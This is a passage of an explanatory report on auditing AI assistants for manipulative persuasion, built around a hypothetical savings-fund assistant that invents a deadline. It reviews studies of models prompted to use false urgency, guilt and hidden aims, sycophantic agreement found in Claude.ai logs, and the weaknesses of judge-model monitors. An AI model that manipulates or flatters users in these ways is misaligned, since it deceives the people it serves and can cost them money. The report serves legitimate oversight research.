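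### Simulated users

The other substitute is a language model that plays the user and can respond to whatever the neutral assistant says. The auditor first has to describe the user to the model, and can easily include too much.

An auditor might read the savings log and describe the user as "trusting, defers to experts". But the user may have deferred *because* the assistant sounded confident. A simulated user with that description will also defer to the neutral assistant, making the two assistants look more alike than they are. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call this look-ahead bias.

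They illustrate it with a shop that recommends one of two items to each customer. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended and the second 20% of the time. The old system recommended each equally often, so half of all customers bought something. If researchers label these customers as buyers or non-buyers and build simulated customers from the labels, half of the simulated customers will buy whichever item is recommended. A new system that always recommends the first item would therefore sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones.

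The errors also build up over a conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues consider how likely real users would be to write the simulated messages, relative to how likely the simulator is to write them. In a perfect simulation this ratio is always 1. If each turn adds a variance of at least η, then:

variance after T turns ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

If η is 0.2, the minimum is 0.2 after one turn and about 5.2 after ten. One remedy is to describe users only by what was true before the conversation, such as their age, their savings and their opening question.

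Even with a fair description, simulated users don't change their minds quite as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in the UK rate their views on three topics, read Reddit comments and rate their views again. Six models then simulated each person. When the models were given a person's actual starting view, five of the six showed no overall bias in one direction. But their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated views also changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts.

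All six models failed without people's real starting views. Adding details of their age, background and personality made no consistent difference. This makes the comparison hard to run from logs alone, because logs leave out people's starting views.

Simulated users may also respond to the wrong things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulated trial might therefore underestimate the harm from guilt trips. In the belief-tracing study, ordinary simulated users shifted more when the persuader just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" than when GPT-5 argued the case. In one example, the repeated assertion moved a simulated user's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%.

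The researchers built a better simulator, which tracks a network of related beliefs and updates them with a version of Bayes' rule. With this simulator, repeating the assertion ranked last of six persuasion methods. With the two ordinary simulators, it ranked first in one and second in the other, ahead of most of the leading AI models. An auditor's ranking of assistants could therefore depend on which simulator they chose. The new simulator was rated much more humanlike by a judge model, but it predicted real people's beliefs only slightly better than the others.

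*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares real and simulated customers using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a model given the customer's profile wrote the customer's next message, and a second model labelled both the real and the simulated message. The simulated customers closely resembled the people who went on to buy. Those who didn't buy said they were busy and stopped replying, while their simulated versions asked about the price. In this group, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and signs of weighing up the purchase rose from 21.9% in the real messages to 40.1% in the simulated ones.

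Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because the simulator then made the eventual buyers too reluctant. So a simulation of the savings trial would probably understate the extra shift. A neutral assistant that mentions the fee should lead more real savers to say no and leave, but simulated savers would tend to stay and ask more questions.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people and found that models with greater general ability weren't reliably more realistic as users. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than the people did.

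*Ψ-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The same AI persuader debated real people and simulations based on those people's descriptions of themselves. A judge model gave the conversations similar scores on three measures: 7.85, 4.81 and 4.94 with people, and 7.50, 4.47 and 4.77 with simulations. The researchers conclude that simulated users are a valid stand-in for people. However, these scores are a model's ratings of the conversations, so they don't show whether the simulations changed their beliefs as much as the people did. Similar averages can also hide large errors about individuals, as Pohl and colleagues found.

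Simulated users are still useful for deciding what to test. An auditor could run thousands of simulated savings conversations overnight, find the replies that seem to move users furthest from the neutral result, and then run a trial of those few replies with real people.

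## Testing whether flagged conversations changed minds

The savings conversation contains a false deadline, and the user was 30 points more confident afterward. This doesn't show that the deadline caused the change, or that other conversations flagged for false urgency also changed minds. Researchers have begun to test whether labels on transcripts measure influence. If they do, people in flagged conversations should change their minds more than people in unflagged ones.

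### How the test works

The test needs belief ratings, so it counts as added measurement. It has three steps:

1. Ask users how confident they are before and after the conversation.
2. Have raters or a judge model label the transcripts without seeing those ratings.
3. Compare the average belief shift in flagged and unflagged conversations.

Suppose the auditor surveys 400 of the fund's users. The 100 whose conversations were flagged shift by an average of 18 points and the other 300 by 14, with a standard deviation of 22 in both groups. The difference is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 9. The flagged conversations might be more influential, but 400 users are too few to tell.

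### Google DeepMind's experiment

Google DeepMind's 2026 study of harmful manipulation involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topic was a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third of the participants talked to a model instructed to promote one side using eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and false urgency. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest read the information cards mentioned earlier.

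The investment task resembles the savings conversation. Participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either talked to a model that favoured one of the funds or read cards, and divided the money again. They could also stake a small real bonus on their choice.

The researchers counted a view as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the promoted way moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that end of the scale. A view flipped if someone crossed the midpoint to the promoted side. These percentages come from the study's counts:

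| Outcome | Told to use tactics | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: willing to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investment: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investment: view flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment: wanted to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
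| Investment: staked some of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: view flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: wanted to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The cards also argued for one side, so the last column shows what one-sided reading can do and doesn't estimate the effect of neutral information. In the health task, the cards took the form of customer reviews, which may be why they did about as well as the models.

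A judge model looked for the eight tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. Across all three subjects, only three of the 12 outcomes differed significantly. These were strengthened views about investments and both measures of belief about supplements.

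The tactics may still have had some effect. The group whose model was told to use them was ahead on all 12 outcomes, though sometimes by less than a point. The outcomes aren't independent, since the same people supplied several of them, but the pattern is what we would expect if the instruction had a small effect. For flipped views on policy, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 10.

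The contrast between the groups was also weaker than the two percentages suggest, because a conversation contains several replies. If each conversation had five replies and tactics appeared in them independently, about 84% of the conversations in the first group and 37% in the second would contain at least one tactic. If encountering a tactic raised the chance of a flip by 10 percentage points, the groups' flip rates would differ by only about 5 points, which a study of this size would usually miss.

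#### Individual tactics

The researchers also checked whether particular tactics were associated with particular outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the promoted direction. Disparaging an out-group and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, such as the news media, were each associated with more change in belief. These are revised results, because the team found a data-filtering error in the original version of the paper.

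The analysis was exploratory and did not adjust for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 tests comes out significant even when there is no real effect, so a single link between a tactic and an outcome needs confirmation. Still, an auditor would have no reason to expect the conversations with the most appeals to guilt to have changed users' minds the most.

#### How accurate the judge model was

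The judge was much more accurate on clear examples than on hard ones. Measured against experts' answers on the clear examples, its accuracy was 94.8%, its precision was 92.8%, and it found 93.8% of the replies that contained the tactic. The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives. Measured against human labels on this set, accuracy fell to 57.3% and precision to 69.9%.

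Some of that drop reflects disagreement among people. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with the judge at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, and with ordinary raters at −0.046, slightly worse than chance. The researchers point out that the judge was closer to the experts than other people were, but 0.15 is still very low, so an auditor should treat such cases as unresolved.

The judge also found tactics more often when a language model played the participant, in 64.5% of replies with the instruction to use tactics and 22.3% with only a goal. Google DeepMind attributes this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. An auditor who estimated the rate of tactics from simulated users could report about twice the rate that real people encounter.

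### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested labels from several existing detectors against people's belief shifts. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations in which people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Each participant picked a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, in this case that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with the model and rated the statement again.

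Some participants talked to a model with no hidden incentive. For the rest, the model was prompted to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim, which was either harmful (serving the system's owner at the user's expense) or meant to benefit the user. The researchers also varied whether the model had information about the participant's background. Beliefs changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting moves in either direction.

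GPT-4o then scored every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects, among them *MentalManip*, the film-script dataset. The researchers compared the scores with the size of each person's belief shift:

| What the judge model rated | Correlation with size of shift |
|---|---|
| Whether the conversation contained mental manipulation | −0.022 |
| Whether it contained manipulation, using a prompt designed for courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
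| Whether the assistant used any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| How truthful the assistant was, using a prompt from research on lying | 0.007 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness combined | −0.021 |
| How persuasive the assistant was overall, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation in the size of the shifts. With this many people, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is about ±0.06, so the study had a good chance of detecting even a fairly weak relationship. If a detector flags half of all conversations and its labels correlate at 0.04 with the shifts, people in the flagged half would have moved only about 1.3 points further on average than the others.

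The rating that did best doesn't measure whether persuasion was fair, so an auditor who used it to find illegitimate persuasion would again count good teaching as manipulation.

The assistant's aim mattered more than the labels did. Shen and colleagues report that a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). Similarly, in Sabour and colleagues' trial, a hidden goal had a large effect on people and a list of tactics added almost nothing. Human raters in the PUPPET study also agreed more on how far the assistant was pursuing a hidden aim (alpha 0.80) than on which tactic it was using (0.47), although they rated only 17 conversations for the aim. For the savings logs, this suggests reading the operator's instructions before counting appeals to emotion.

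### Predicting the shift from the transcript

An auditor could skip the tactics and ask a language model directly how far the user's belief moved. Shen and colleagues tried this with four models. Each read the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating:

| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Average miss (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
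| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

Unlike the average miss, the average error shows whether a model tends to predict too low or too high. GPT-4o predicted too low, Llama and Gemini predicted too high, and DeepSeek showed no clear tendency either way. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores made little difference, except to DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42.

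These correlations are much higher than the detectors' scores, but the two tasks differed. The researchers compared the detectors' scores with the *size* of the shift, and the predictions with both its size and its direction. A reader can often predict the direction from which side the assistant argues. The predicting models were also given each person's starting rating, which is informative even without the conversation, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. The general persuasiveness rating is a closer comparison because it was also compared with the signed shift, where its correlation was 0.095, but it was still made without the starting rating.

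The predictions were also not very useful for individuals. People shifted by 15.7 points on average, so a guess of no change would have been off by that much. GPT-4o improved on this by less than 1.5 points, and Llama did slightly worse. All four models slightly beat the guess of no change on a measure that penalises large misses more heavily. These models are now old, and current ones may well predict better.

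Errors that are small on average can still distort a comparison between assistants. Llama was less accurate when the assistant had a harmful aim, because it predicted too much change. An auditor using Llama to compare the fund's assistant with an honest one could therefore find a difference that came partly from Llama's errors. Ordinary logs also contain no first rating, so a model reading the savings conversation would have to guess both the initial 40% and the final 70%.

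### Why the labels and the shifts might come apart

The simplest explanation is that tactics of this kind don't persuade people much. Other research supports this. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments in several countries, reports an analysis of 27 strategies that chatbots used on voters. Supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also found that facts worked better than several strategies that were more psychological. If so, most auditors would be reluctant to flag the behaviour that best predicts a belief shift.

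Some tactics may even backfire. A saver who reads "Your children will pay for it if you leave this money in the bank" might resent the remark and become less interested in the fund. This would fit the results for guilt and fear in the Google DeepMind study. It would also complicate the PUPPET results, because their measure of shift size counts a move away from the assistant's position the same as a move toward it.

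There is another explanation for those results, though. An assistant may resort to pressure when it meets resistance, so that tactics appear mostly in conversations with people who were hard to persuade anyway. Suppose 100 of the fund's users are doubtful and 100 are receptive, and that pressure adds 3 points to everyone's shift:

| | Shift without pressure | Shift with pressure | Number pressured |
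|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful users | 5 | 8 | 80 |
| Receptive users | 20 | 23 | 20 |

The average shift is 11 points in the pressured conversations and 17 in the others, so the labels would correlate negatively with belief change even though the pressure worked on every user.

Random assignment removes this problem, but both studies used it only in part. Google DeepMind randomly assigned the instruction to use tactics, so resistance can't explain why the first two columns of its results are so close. Neither study randomly assigned the individual tactics or the behaviour that the PUPPET detectors were meant to identify. Argyle et al. (2025) came closer by having GPT-4 follow one of four persuasion strategies while talking to Americans about immigration and school policy. A trial for auditors could assign one tactic at a time and keep the facts the same, although the model might still omit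 the assigned tactic or add others.

Poor measurement could also hide a real relationship. Suppose 30% of conversations contain a tactic, and a judge model catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A true correlation of 0.20 between tactics and belief shift would then appear as about 0.12. If half of the variation in people's reported shifts were also noise, the observed correlation would drop to about 0.09. In a study of 1,035 people, noise on this scale could hide a true correlation of up to about 0.14, but not a strong one.

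Both studies also used single sessions with low stakes. Participants changed their minds enough to test whether the labels predicted those changes. But a deadline puts little pressure on someone who knows they are in a study and that no offer will expire. Tactics that depend on a relationship, such as making a lonely user feel guilty about leaving, may need weeks to work.

Given these explanations, some tactics may still matter in particular settings, but that doesn't justify using tactic labels as a general measure of effect. An auditor who finds false urgency in 5% of one assistant's conversations and 10% of another's can't conclude from those rates that the second assistant changed twice as many minds, or even that it changed more.

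### When a failed attempt still counts

The results are much weaker evidence about whether the labels identify wrongdoing. A fraudster who emails a thousand people and gets no replies has still attempted fraud, so nobody would test a fraud detector by checking whether the recipients lost money. A label such as "false urgency" likewise records what the assistant did, so we can't tell from belief shifts whether the label is right.

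A tactic can work on a few users even if its average effect is near zero, which weakens the objection that auditors needn't count such tactics because they do little harm. Suppose the Friday deadline has no effect on 97 users in 100 and raises the confidence of the other three by 40 points. Those three could put their savings in the wrong place as a result, but the average rises by only 1.2 points. With the usual standard deviation of 22, a trial would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

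The people at greatest risk may also be missing from the trial. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that evaluations should measure attempts as well as success, partly because an attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt or influence vulnerable people the testers hadn't considered.

How much a null result matters depends on the standard. If a good trial found that the deadline had no effect, an operator accused under Article 5 of the EU AI Act could reasonably offer it as evidence that significant harm was unlikely, but it would not be a defence under Anthropic's rule against false urgency.

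### From the laboratory to ordinary use

There is little direct evidence so far on whether any of these effects are as large outside experiments, but there are good reasons to expect them to be smaller. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), who compare chatbots with ordinary political campaigning, separate two steps in persuasion: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Researchers pay participants to complete the first step. If a conversation moves those who have it by 10 points but only one voter in 20 would ever start one, the average effect on all voters is half a point. Low uptake matters a great deal for predicting elections but less for an audit, because the people in the logs did start a conversation, though some of them may have skimmed the replies.

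Experiments can also stop people from checking claims as they usually would. In Google DeepMind's policy task, participants couldn't leave the browser window, which kept them from discovering that the charities in the study were invented. Outside an experiment, someone deciding where to put their savings can open another tab and look up the terms of an offer.

Other differences could make real effects larger. The savings user had a decision to make and may have trusted the assistant after months of good answers about other things. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme or high-stakes harms, so they say their data may understate how manipulation works in more serious settings. They also didn't follow up with participants to see whether the shifts lasted. The persuasion experiments with debaters suggest that many would have faded within months, but that would be too late for someone who had already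 moved their savings to meet a Friday deadline.

Even within experiments, results carry over poorly from one setting to another. Google DeepMind found that, relative to the cards, its models had much more influence over investments than over supplements. Participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to commit to an action. An effect measured among American volunteers is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on a fund's customers in Mumbai, and a survey of those customers' beliefs may not show what they will do.

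The fund's operator could get closer to an answer than any laboratory because it can see whether people move their money. It could remove the false deadline for everyone, rather than run a trial with one, and compare the share of users who moved their savings in the weeks before and after. If the share fell from 12% to 8%, the deadline might have been responsible, or the market might have dropped in the same month. Transfers into a similar fund whose assistant never mentioned a deadline would help to distinguish these explanations.

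## Running the checks on millions of conversations

Suppose the fund's assistant holds a million conversations a year. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, so the auditor has to leave most of the reading to software. Even a 1% error rate would then mean thousands of wrong labels.

### From logs to an estimate

An audit on this scale has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations from the period under audit.
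2. Screen the sample with a cheap model, which discards conversations where the problem can hardly arise, such as requests to reset a password.
3. Have a stronger judge model label the rest by the codebook.
4. Have people label some of the same conversations without seeing the judge's labels, along with some that the screen discarded.
5. Use the human labels to estimate how often the software is wrong, and correct the rate accordingly.
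6. Report the corrected rate with an interval that allows for both sampling and labelling errors.

A random sample can give some conversations a higher chance of being picked than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The system is more likely to pick posts with many views or a high automated risk score. It then gives those posts less weight, so that picking them more often doesn't inflate the estimate.

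An auditor of the fund's logs could find more false deadlines for the same effort by sampling one in 10 of the conversations in which the assistant mentions a date and one in 1,000 of the rest. The auditor would then count each sampled conversation in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 1,000. Every conversation still needs some chance of selection, or the audit will never find a deadline that the assistant words in an unexpected way.

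The human labels in the fourth step can also be wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people's judgement is distorted when the thing they are looking for is rare. Someone who has read 500 harmless conversations in a row may well miss the next false deadline. Including more known cases among the practice items on which labellers get feedback might help.

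### When bad conversations are rare

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains false urgency. The judge model flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No false urgency | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

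The judge classifies about 99% of the conversations correctly, but only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. An operator who disciplined staff or withdrew a product because of a single flag would usually be acting on a false positive.

Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is, as the tests on film dialogues showed. If 8% of conversations contained false urgency, the same judge would have a precision of about 89%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, wrongly flagging just 0.1% of the rest makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false flags, as long as it still finds enough real violations.

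If a second judge with the same error rates reads only the 10,890 flagged conversations, it should keep 810 of the correct flags and about 100 of the wrong ones, which raises precision to 89%. This assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Two language models may well misread the same honest mention of a tax deadline, so a person still needs to read a sample of the remaining flagged conversations.

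### Correcting the rate

An auditor who only wants to know how common false urgency is can tolerate wrong flags by correcting for them. The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for judge models:

estimated rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge flagged 1.089% of the conversations, so the estimate is:

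(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

This is the true rate of one in 1,000. But if the judge's specificity is really 98.9% and the auditor still enters 99%, the judge flags 11,889 conversations and the formula gives 0.0021, about twice the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the estimate falls below zero.

Measuring specificity that precisely takes many human labels. With 1,000 innocent conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, six times the rate the auditor is trying to estimate. Cutting the margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 conversations.

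*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to look for pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, ran into the same problem. It describes the corrected count as meaningless when only about one report in 1,000 is a real case, unless specificity is nearly perfect. It instead applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first screen, 78% of which were real cases.

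The fund's auditor can do something similar by having people read a random 500 of the 10,890 flagged conversations. If 41 of them contain false urgency, then probably between about 630 and 1,150 of all the flagged conversations do. People should also read some unflagged conversations. If they read 3,000 and find no false urgency, the rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 990 cases. The auditor could then report that between about 630 and 2,100 of the million conversations contained false urgency. That range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require knowing the judge's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point.

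Someone also has to read the conversations when an audit finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge model that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing. No formula can estimate the real failure rate from such a judge's count of zero.

#### Comparing two assistants

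Small errors in specificity can also make two equally honest assistants look different. Suppose the fund's assistant and a rival's both use false urgency in one conversation in 1,000. The judge's specificity is 99% for the rival's assistant but 98.9% for the fund's, perhaps because that assistant writes more emphatically. An auditor who uses 99% to correct both assistants' flag rates will conclude that the fund's assistant uses false urgency about twice as often.

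Fiedler (2026) studied this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using judge models that marked exam answers. He measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting one model's scores with error rates estimated on another model's answers sometimes made the comparison between models worse than using the raw scores. In one case, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model first with high confidence.

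Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before relying on any correction. To calculate the uncertainty, he redraws random samples many times from both the human-labelled answers and the larger set, recalculating the estimate each time. Redrawing only from the larger set makes the uncertainty interval too narrow, because it treats the judge's error rates as known.

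### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The main published example of such an audit is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. It looks for what it calls disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. Disempowerment is broader than illegitimate persuasion, since people may hand over a decision without any pressure. But false claims and deference are central to it, and several of the criteria concern these.

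The researchers sampled 1,499,397 interactions from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out all but 110,233 of them (7.35%). A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales of distortion potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions that might make distortion more likely. The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it:

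| What the judge rated | What "severe" means | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
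| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis, for example | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without the assistant | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats the assistant as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 |

Sharma and colleagues measured *potential* because a user's values rarely appear in a transcript. If an assistant drafts a break-up message and the user sends it, the message may express what the user feels or replace it with something else. They compare this potential to the power a doctor has over a patient through expertise and control over prescriptions, whether or not the doctor misuses it.

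The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who come to regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

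The savings conversation shows what such an audit could miss. The codebook lists "you know better than me" as an example of moderate authority projection, but only as part of a regular pattern, so the savings user's single remark would probably count as mild. The invented deadline is fabricated information and could count as severe, but only if the judge has the terms of the offer. The study also covered only Claude.ai, so it wouldn't have included an assistant on a fund company's website.

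#### Finding patterns with Clio

The researchers used Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) developed at Anthropic, to learn what the flagged conversations had in common without reading them. A language model answers the same question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar answers, drops groups with too few people or conversations, and has a model write a short description of each remaining group. Another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

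In the descriptions, the most common route to a distorted view of reality was Claude's emphatic agreement with what the user already believed. Outright fabrication was rare. Users often asked for the responses that put them at risk, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?" An auditor who looks only for an assistant pushing its own views could therefore find nothing wrong with most of these conversations.

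Clio's groups are much less useful for measuring how common a problem is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if the question assumes a problem, the model will find one in every conversation, so the model should always be able to answer "nothing notable". The descriptions also tend to overstate problems, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". To measure rates, Anthropic recommends fixed categories like those Sharma and colleagues used.

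Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into the right topics, but they didn't test how well it can judge an assistant's behaviour. They also say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent.

### How much the validation can show

Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A judge that rated everything "mild" would pass unless the person's rating was "severe", and random ratings would pass between half and three quarters of the time. The judge's rating matched the person's exactly in 74.3% of cases, according to the paper's appendix.

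The test also used only 50 conversations, all in English, each with seven ratings, and one person labelled them. Anthropic had run a larger test in an earlier study of emotional conversations. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that three people first agreed on how to label 11 conversations and then labelled 100 independently. Claude's labels matched theirs in 84% to 94% of cases, depending on the question.

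The headline rates depend most on whether the judge can tell "moderate" from "severe", which the within-one-level figure doesn't measure. The judge rated about one conversation in 245 as moderate for reality distortion. If it mistakenly rated one moderate conversation as severe for every five it correctly rated as moderate, those errors would make up about 0.08% of the sample, as much as the entire severe rate.

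If the judge wrongly labeled as severe just 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screen, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, and the study found only about 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate, because even if the judge wrongly labeled none of them severe, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

The evidence for *actual* distortion is even weaker, because the researchers had only a handful of genuine examples to test those labels on. They looked for signs of distorted beliefs in roughly 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, and found them in about 720. A false-alarm rate of one in 10 would be enough to produce all 720, so the figure is a lower bound only if false alarms were much rarer than that.

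The screen also discards some conversations it should keep. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it discarded about 12% of those the judge rated moderate or severe on any scale. The test compared the screen with the judge rather than with people, so it doesn't count cases that both models missed. The screen discarded 78% of all conversations in that test but 93% in the main study, so the share of bad conversations it lost may have differed too.

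The published confidence intervals, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for distorted beliefs, account for sampling error but not for any of these labelling errors. Sharma and colleagues say their results aren't high-precision estimates. The study gives good reason to think severe cases are uncommon in this traffic, but we can't tell from it whether the true rate of severe reality distortion is nearer one in 500 or one in 5,000.

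### Approval from the people affected

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that, on each of three scales, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

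So an auditor who took satisfaction as a sign of fair treatment would tend to pass the conversations that most need attention. The savings user might rate the assistant highly on Thursday and learn about the deadline a month later. Asking users again once they have learned the facts would be more informative, though this counts as added measurement.

The users who rate conversations are also self-selected, which makes trends hard to interpret. Moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different kinds of users began leaving ratings.

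Ratings can also affect how developers train models. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies so that training can favour the better ones. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies didn't make such replies much more or less common. The preference model therefore didn't reflect users' apparent liking for these replies, but it didn't correct the problem either.

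### Privacy and outside auditors

People tell AI assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, so companies have good reason not to share their logs. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a trial in which outside researchers ran their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and couldn't block unwelcome findings.

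This may be the closest anyone has come to independently auditing a company's logs, although none of the three groups set out to measure illegitimate persuasion. Stanford's results are still relevant because people delegated work with serious consequences in more than half of the conversations it studied, especially when they wanted legal or financial guidance.

The outside researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't easily tell when a badly worded question had produced misleading results. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a misphrased question had spoiled them.

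Anyone can apply Sharma and colleagues' published codebook to the public conversations in WildChat and check every label against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, so a rate measured there wouldn't apply to Claude.ai or to a fund's customers.

Researchers also disagree about how well summaries protect people's privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and planted conversations in it to draw out details of artificial medical chats. They recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic says privacy specialists at Imperial College London couldn't identify any users from its published results, and it considers attacks with planted conversations impractical. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't adequately test for their kind of attack, and think only mathematical guarantees of privacy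 will be enough.

Stronger privacy protection can make an audit less sensitive. If the tool drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations, a false deadline that appeared in 30 won't appear in the results. Anthropic lifts these limits for its own safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can read flagged conversations. An outside auditor could ask for similar access on a small scale, such as reading 500 flagged conversations in a secure room.

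### Influence spread over many sessions

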